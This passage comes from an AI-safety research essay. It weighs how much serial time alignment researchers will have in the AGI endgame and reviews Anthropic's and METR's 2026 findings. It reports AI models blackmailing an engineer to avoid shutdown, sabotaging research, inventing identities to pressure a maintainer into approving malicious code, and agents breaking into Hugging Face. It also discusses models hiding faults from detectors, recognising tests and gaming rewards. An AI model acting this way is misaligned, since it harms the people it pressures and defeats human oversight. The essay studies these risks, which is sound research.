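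Suppose that half of each serial year is thinking and half is waiting for experiments. AI that thinks ten times as fast would then finish a year's work in 0.55 years, so the final year would yield about 1.8 serial years, slightly less than the long pieces of work need. Even if thinking took no time, the final year would yield 2 serial years, which is only just enough.

Trammell also discusses coordinating researchers, which should be easier with AIs than with people, since AIs can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. But copies of one model also share its blind spots. He suspects that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Shared blind spots would be a serious handicap for alignment if Soares is right that the field needs people who see the problem differently.

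These limits apply to capabilities research as well. In Trammell's analysis, if the tools for dividing up research improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, AI progress still speeds up, but more gradually. If the tools improve slowly enough, there is never runaway growth. Either outcome would give safety researchers more calendar time in the endgame. He says hardly anyone has measured how fast these tools improve. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping.

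### Where no program can check the answer

Many of the new proofs in mathematics come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An AI can therefore try thousands of arguments and throw away the failures before a person reads anything. Alignment lacks this advantage because no program can check the claim that an AGI with certain motivations will stay safe once it has real power.

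AI should greatly speed up the parts of alignment that can be turned into mathematics. But somebody still has to decide whether the definitions fit a real AGI, which is the problem of validation that Byrnes knew from his engineering days. Mathematicians face a milder form of this problem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his own best theorems as shockingly easy to prove, in a few pages, once the preliminaries are right. Much of the work still missing in alignment is on preliminaries of this kind.

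People also have to understand what the AI has found. OpenAI released 372 results on one day in October 2026, including a proof of a conjecture that Moshkovitz had worked towards for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that almost nobody understood any of the proofs at the time, and that Moshkovitz found one of them read as if its author were on psychedelics. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, thinks that understanding the recent solutions could take years. Mathematicians can rely on a checked proof in the meantime, but a developer that has to choose an AGI's motivations can't safely rely on an argument that nobody understands and no program can check.

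Some researchers are working on scalable oversight, which means ways for people to judge AI work that they couldn't have done themselves. Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution, debated it in August 2026. In gustaf's record of the debate, *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky says that today's institutions, or any much like them, cannot align AI that is far more capable than humans, and Irving signals strong disagreement. If Irving is right, late researchers could make much more use of AI than Soares's model allows.

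It also helps that AI became good at research before it could act independently across the wider world. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, calls this a lucky order for safety. If the first fast-thinking AI had been the brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects, researchers would have needed help from a system they didn't yet trust.

But Snider agrees that AI that makes such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research. This changes the extended model, because the same tools that speed up alignment also bring AGI closer. Suppose again that AGI is 24 years off at the old pace, and that AI changes the speed of both alignment and capabilities research once only a year's worth of capabilities work remains.

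| Speed of capabilities research | Speed of serial alignment work | Time until AGI from that point | Total serial years for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 times | 12 months | 25 |
| 2 times | 2 times | 6 months | 24 |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 4 months | 23.5 |
| 2 times | 4 times | 6 months | 25 |

If AI doubles both speeds, alignment is still a year short. If AI speeds up capabilities research more, alignment researchers end up with less serial time than they would have had without it. The third row seems more likely than the fourth unless developers deliberately put alignment first, because capabilities researchers have many targets that a computer can score, such as the cost of training a model to a given standard, while the hardest questions in alignment have none. A funder who saves all their money for the endgame is therefore counting on developers to hold back capabilities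 research when their rivals are closest behind.

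## What work on near-AGI systems has shown, and what to study now

Endgame researchers will have the real system to study, and Bostrom's idea of a safety windfall depends on their learning from it quickly. Byrnes doubts that seeing a fault is enough to fix it. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* he imagines a researcher who has the code of an early AGI and can repeatedly make it deceive people, but may still not know how to prevent the deception. An apparent fix may only make the AGI better at not getting caught. Or the real fix may be to abandon the whole approach and start again when there is no time left.

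Suppose an AI lies in 20 out of 100 conversations, and a lie detector catches 15 of the lies. Developers train the AI until the detector catches only one. The AI may have almost stopped lying, or it may still lie 20 times but in ways the detector mostly misses. The developers can't tell which from the detector alone, so they need a second test that wasn't used in the training.

### Training Claude not to blackmail

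Nobody can try this on an AGI yet, but Anthropic has tried to fix a fault in its LLM, Claude. In 2025 it published tests that put LLMs from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the LLMs blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour away. The researchers worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option 22% of the time across three tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

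They think the cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chat without tools. They suspect that in an unfamiliar dilemma, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which fits this explanation.

The team first trained Claude on dilemmas much like the tests, using only examples in which the AI did the right thing. They then tried conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

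| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful choices on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI's ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About zero |

Training on examples that resembled the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of problems. The model trained to give advice also did better on an older version of those audits.

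The first result supports a mild version of Byrnes's warning, because an obvious fix can produce an excellent test score and change little else. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect. Anthropic used it on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the two models differ in other ways.

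Failing to generalise is different from hiding a fault. Byrnes's imaginary AGI keeps deceiving people and gets better at concealing it. Claude learned to behave well in one kind of situation but kept misbehaving in others, where the audits could still catch it. However, the developers could no longer use the test to detect the wider problem.

One reader of the results suggested that the advice may have made Claude more likely to recognise the dilemmas as tests, which would be closer to concealment. The scores can't rule this out. Anthropic trained the underlying models before it published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario couldn't have been in their training data, but they could still have recognised it as artificial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may detect tests more often than the company believes.

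The advice result is more encouraging, because it suggests that researchers with a faulty system to study can find a fix that works well beyond the training examples. Anthropic noticed the problem while training Claude 4 and was using new methods by Claude Opus 4.5, about six months later. A similar effort would fit into the 1.3-year pause that Bostrom's model recommends.

However, the fix depended on details that would have been hard to guess. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the trained model still made the harmful choice 19% of the time. A team with only a few weeks might have tried advice without the rewriting, seen little improvement and given up.

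*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why such details matter. The researchers had models read documents about how they should behave, then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could learn different values from them, depending on the documents they had read.

Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their documents and advice would stop an AI from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

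Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Success against blackmail was evidently not a general solution. According to Anthropic's account, as reported by Bot Mutiny, a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, invented identities during a UK AI Security Institute test to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code.

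### Safe because it is weak

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that the previous report had rated it "very low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the "low" rating for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

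If a model is safe mostly because it is weak, the argument for its safety stops holding as models become stronger. By definition, it does not apply to an AGI that could permanently escape human control. Developers of such an AGI would need good evidence about its motives, and METR's reviewers did not think Anthropic had enough evidence of that kind about its model.

Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. It can't show that the models have dangerous motives, but it does suggest that a record of harmless behaviour by today's LLMs is weak evidence that the methods that produced it will work on AGI.

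### Has the endgame begun?

Byrnes allowed in 2023 that the endgame might already have begun. Research at Anthropic is now one reason to take that possibility more seriously. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and they thought AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

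The uncertainty is large. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives 1.9 as the main estimate from Anthropic's combined benchmark score, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

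METR found that AI on its own could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that it might soon. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration at roughly twice the rate of progress before AI began to help. In August, the company said in the public version of a report that it hadn't reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected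 from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

A company can cross that threshold without having any AI that could escape permanently, so crossing it is only indirect evidence that the endgame has begun. But the time left may be shorter than past progress would suggest. Remaining capabilities work that would have taken four years at the old pace would take two at the new one.

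Safety research may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Some of the central questions in alignment are of this kind. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion. The public therefore can't tell from the assessment how much of the faster research was for safety.

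Paul Christiano gave a more direct warning in November 2026, telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reports in *"Sock puppets"* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is close to the kind of fault that Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to fix. If Christiano is right about the timing, the endgame has begun or will begin very soon. But his warning is a forecast, and other experts disagree with it.

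There have also been real failures of control. METR lists an investigation into OpenAI agents that coordinated on an unauthorised message board and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was serious, but it ended, so it doesn't meet Byrnes's definition, which requires a loss of control that people can't reverse.

### Byrnes's doubts about LLMs

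Byrnes still expects AGI to come from a future kind of AI that learns from rewards and plans ahead, as he thinks human brains do. In early 2026 he told Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that LLMs instead get most of their power from imitating what people have written. He doesn't think LLMs could wipe out humanity and then run the world by themselves.

Byrnes used to say that LLMs would "plateau", and now regrets the word. In a June 2026 note added to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he compares LLMs to chess engines. Each new version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, but no chess engine is going to take over the world. LLMs may likewise keep improving at many things but always remain bad at others that matter.

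In the same month, Byrnes guessed that AGI was 5 to 25 years away, but added that it might be more than 25 or fewer than 5. He told Liron that, if he had to pick a number, he would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%. Liron had become slightly more hopeful after seeing how obedient Anthropic's coding agent was. This did not reassure Byrnes, because he expects the next kind of AI to have a very different disposition.

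If Byrnes is right, METR's estimate is little help in predicting when the endgame will begin, because Anthropic may be moving twice as fast along a path that doesn't lead to AGI. He thinks LLMs will help somebody invent the next kind of AI only as good software tools do, without contributing much of the thinking.

Several readers challenged Byrnes. One argued that the obvious route to AGI was to give LLMs far more practice on varied tasks, with rewards for success. The reader guessed that such training used about 20% of the computing power and might one day use 80% or 95%. Byrnes replied that he already counts such training as part of what "LLM" means, and still expects it to fall short. Another reader agreed with his description of 2026 LLMs, but saw a fairly smooth path from them to dangerous AGI, which AI companies could plausibly follow within several years.

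Byrnes's position is hard to assess because he has never published his full case against LLMs and doesn't plan to. That is consistent with his view of dangerous secrets, but readers have to take much of his case on trust. He also told Liron that he doesn't consider himself an expert on what LLMs can do and hadn't yet installed a coding agent.

Byrnes told Liron that LLMs struggle more as tasks move further from anything people have done before. That argument weakened later in the year, when AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. He could still say that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers, and METR's finding about the most important parts of model training fits his view so far. But the LLM route to AGI looks more plausible in December 2026 than it did in June, when he made his guess.

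Both sides could also be right, with LLMs becoming dangerous first and brain-like AI following some years later. Byrnes would bet against LLMs taking over without becoming superintelligent, but says it is hard to be sure. If people survived the first endgame, they would face a second, and many of their earlier methods might not apply to the new system.

### Choosing research without knowing the answer

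Some work is worth doing now in either case. Byrnes's examples include the list of interpretability projects and research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. For example, a thief might replace a diamond that an AI is guarding and feed the cameras a false picture. The AI may know about the theft, but if people trained it by rewarding answers that look right to them, it may have learned to describe what the cameras show. A good solution would help with the faults Byrnes fears most, those that seem fixed but are only hidden.

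The experiments on Claude also suggest building tests now and keeping them out of training. Once developers train on a test, they learn much less from a good score. Unused tests take time to make, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to train on them. The tests may not suit a different kind of AGI, but the practice of holding some back would still apply.

The usefulness of other research depends more on what kind of AGI is built. Training on documents and advice relies on how LLMs learn from text, and Byrnes thinks most research on aligning LLMs doesn't apply to the AGI he expects. His own work on rewards that lead an AI to care about people will be less useful if AGI is an LLM.

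People can also plan for each possible answer to an open question about capabilities, as Byrnes suggests to the colleague who wants to know his secrets. For example, he thinks a pause in training very large models would probably help if AGI will come from LLMs much like those of 2023, but would probably do harm if AGI needs quite different algorithms, because it would push researchers towards finding them. Campaigners could prepare a policy for each case before they know which is true.

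The work involved in this kind of planning grows quickly with the number of questions. Three yes-or-no questions give eight possible combinations of answers, and ten give 1,024, so planners will have to concentrate on the few questions whose answers would change what people do.

| | If LLMs are already leading to AGI | If AGI will be a different kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Work useful now** | Interpretability projects on current models; eliciting latent knowledge; alignment training that generalises; tests kept out of training | Eliciting latent knowledge; rewards that lead an AI to care about people; teaching future researchers |
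| **Contingency plans** | Which test results should stop a launch; what access outside evaluators will get | A plan for each likely answer about how AGI learns; ways to limit the spread of dangerous ideas |
| **Work that must wait for the system** | Audits of each new model for hidden aims, which have to start now | Checks of the finished source code; audits of what the AGI has learned |

The two columns don't need equal numbers of people. Work on LLMs is more urgent if the endgame has begun, and researchers can run experiments on them today. Byrnes told Liron that he never wants to discourage anyone from working on LLM safety.

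In 2023, Byrnes noticed that some safety researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that AGI wouldn't be based on LLMs, but talked and acted as if that chance were zero. He thought the most charitable explanation was that LLMs were the more urgent and tractable case. That is a good reason for most researchers to work on LLMs, but a poor reason for nearly all of them to do so. If a funder believes there is a 30% chance of a different kind of AGI and only 2 researchers in 100 are preparing for it, the next researcher may well do more good by joining those two, especially if the work involves many years of steps that must be done one after another.
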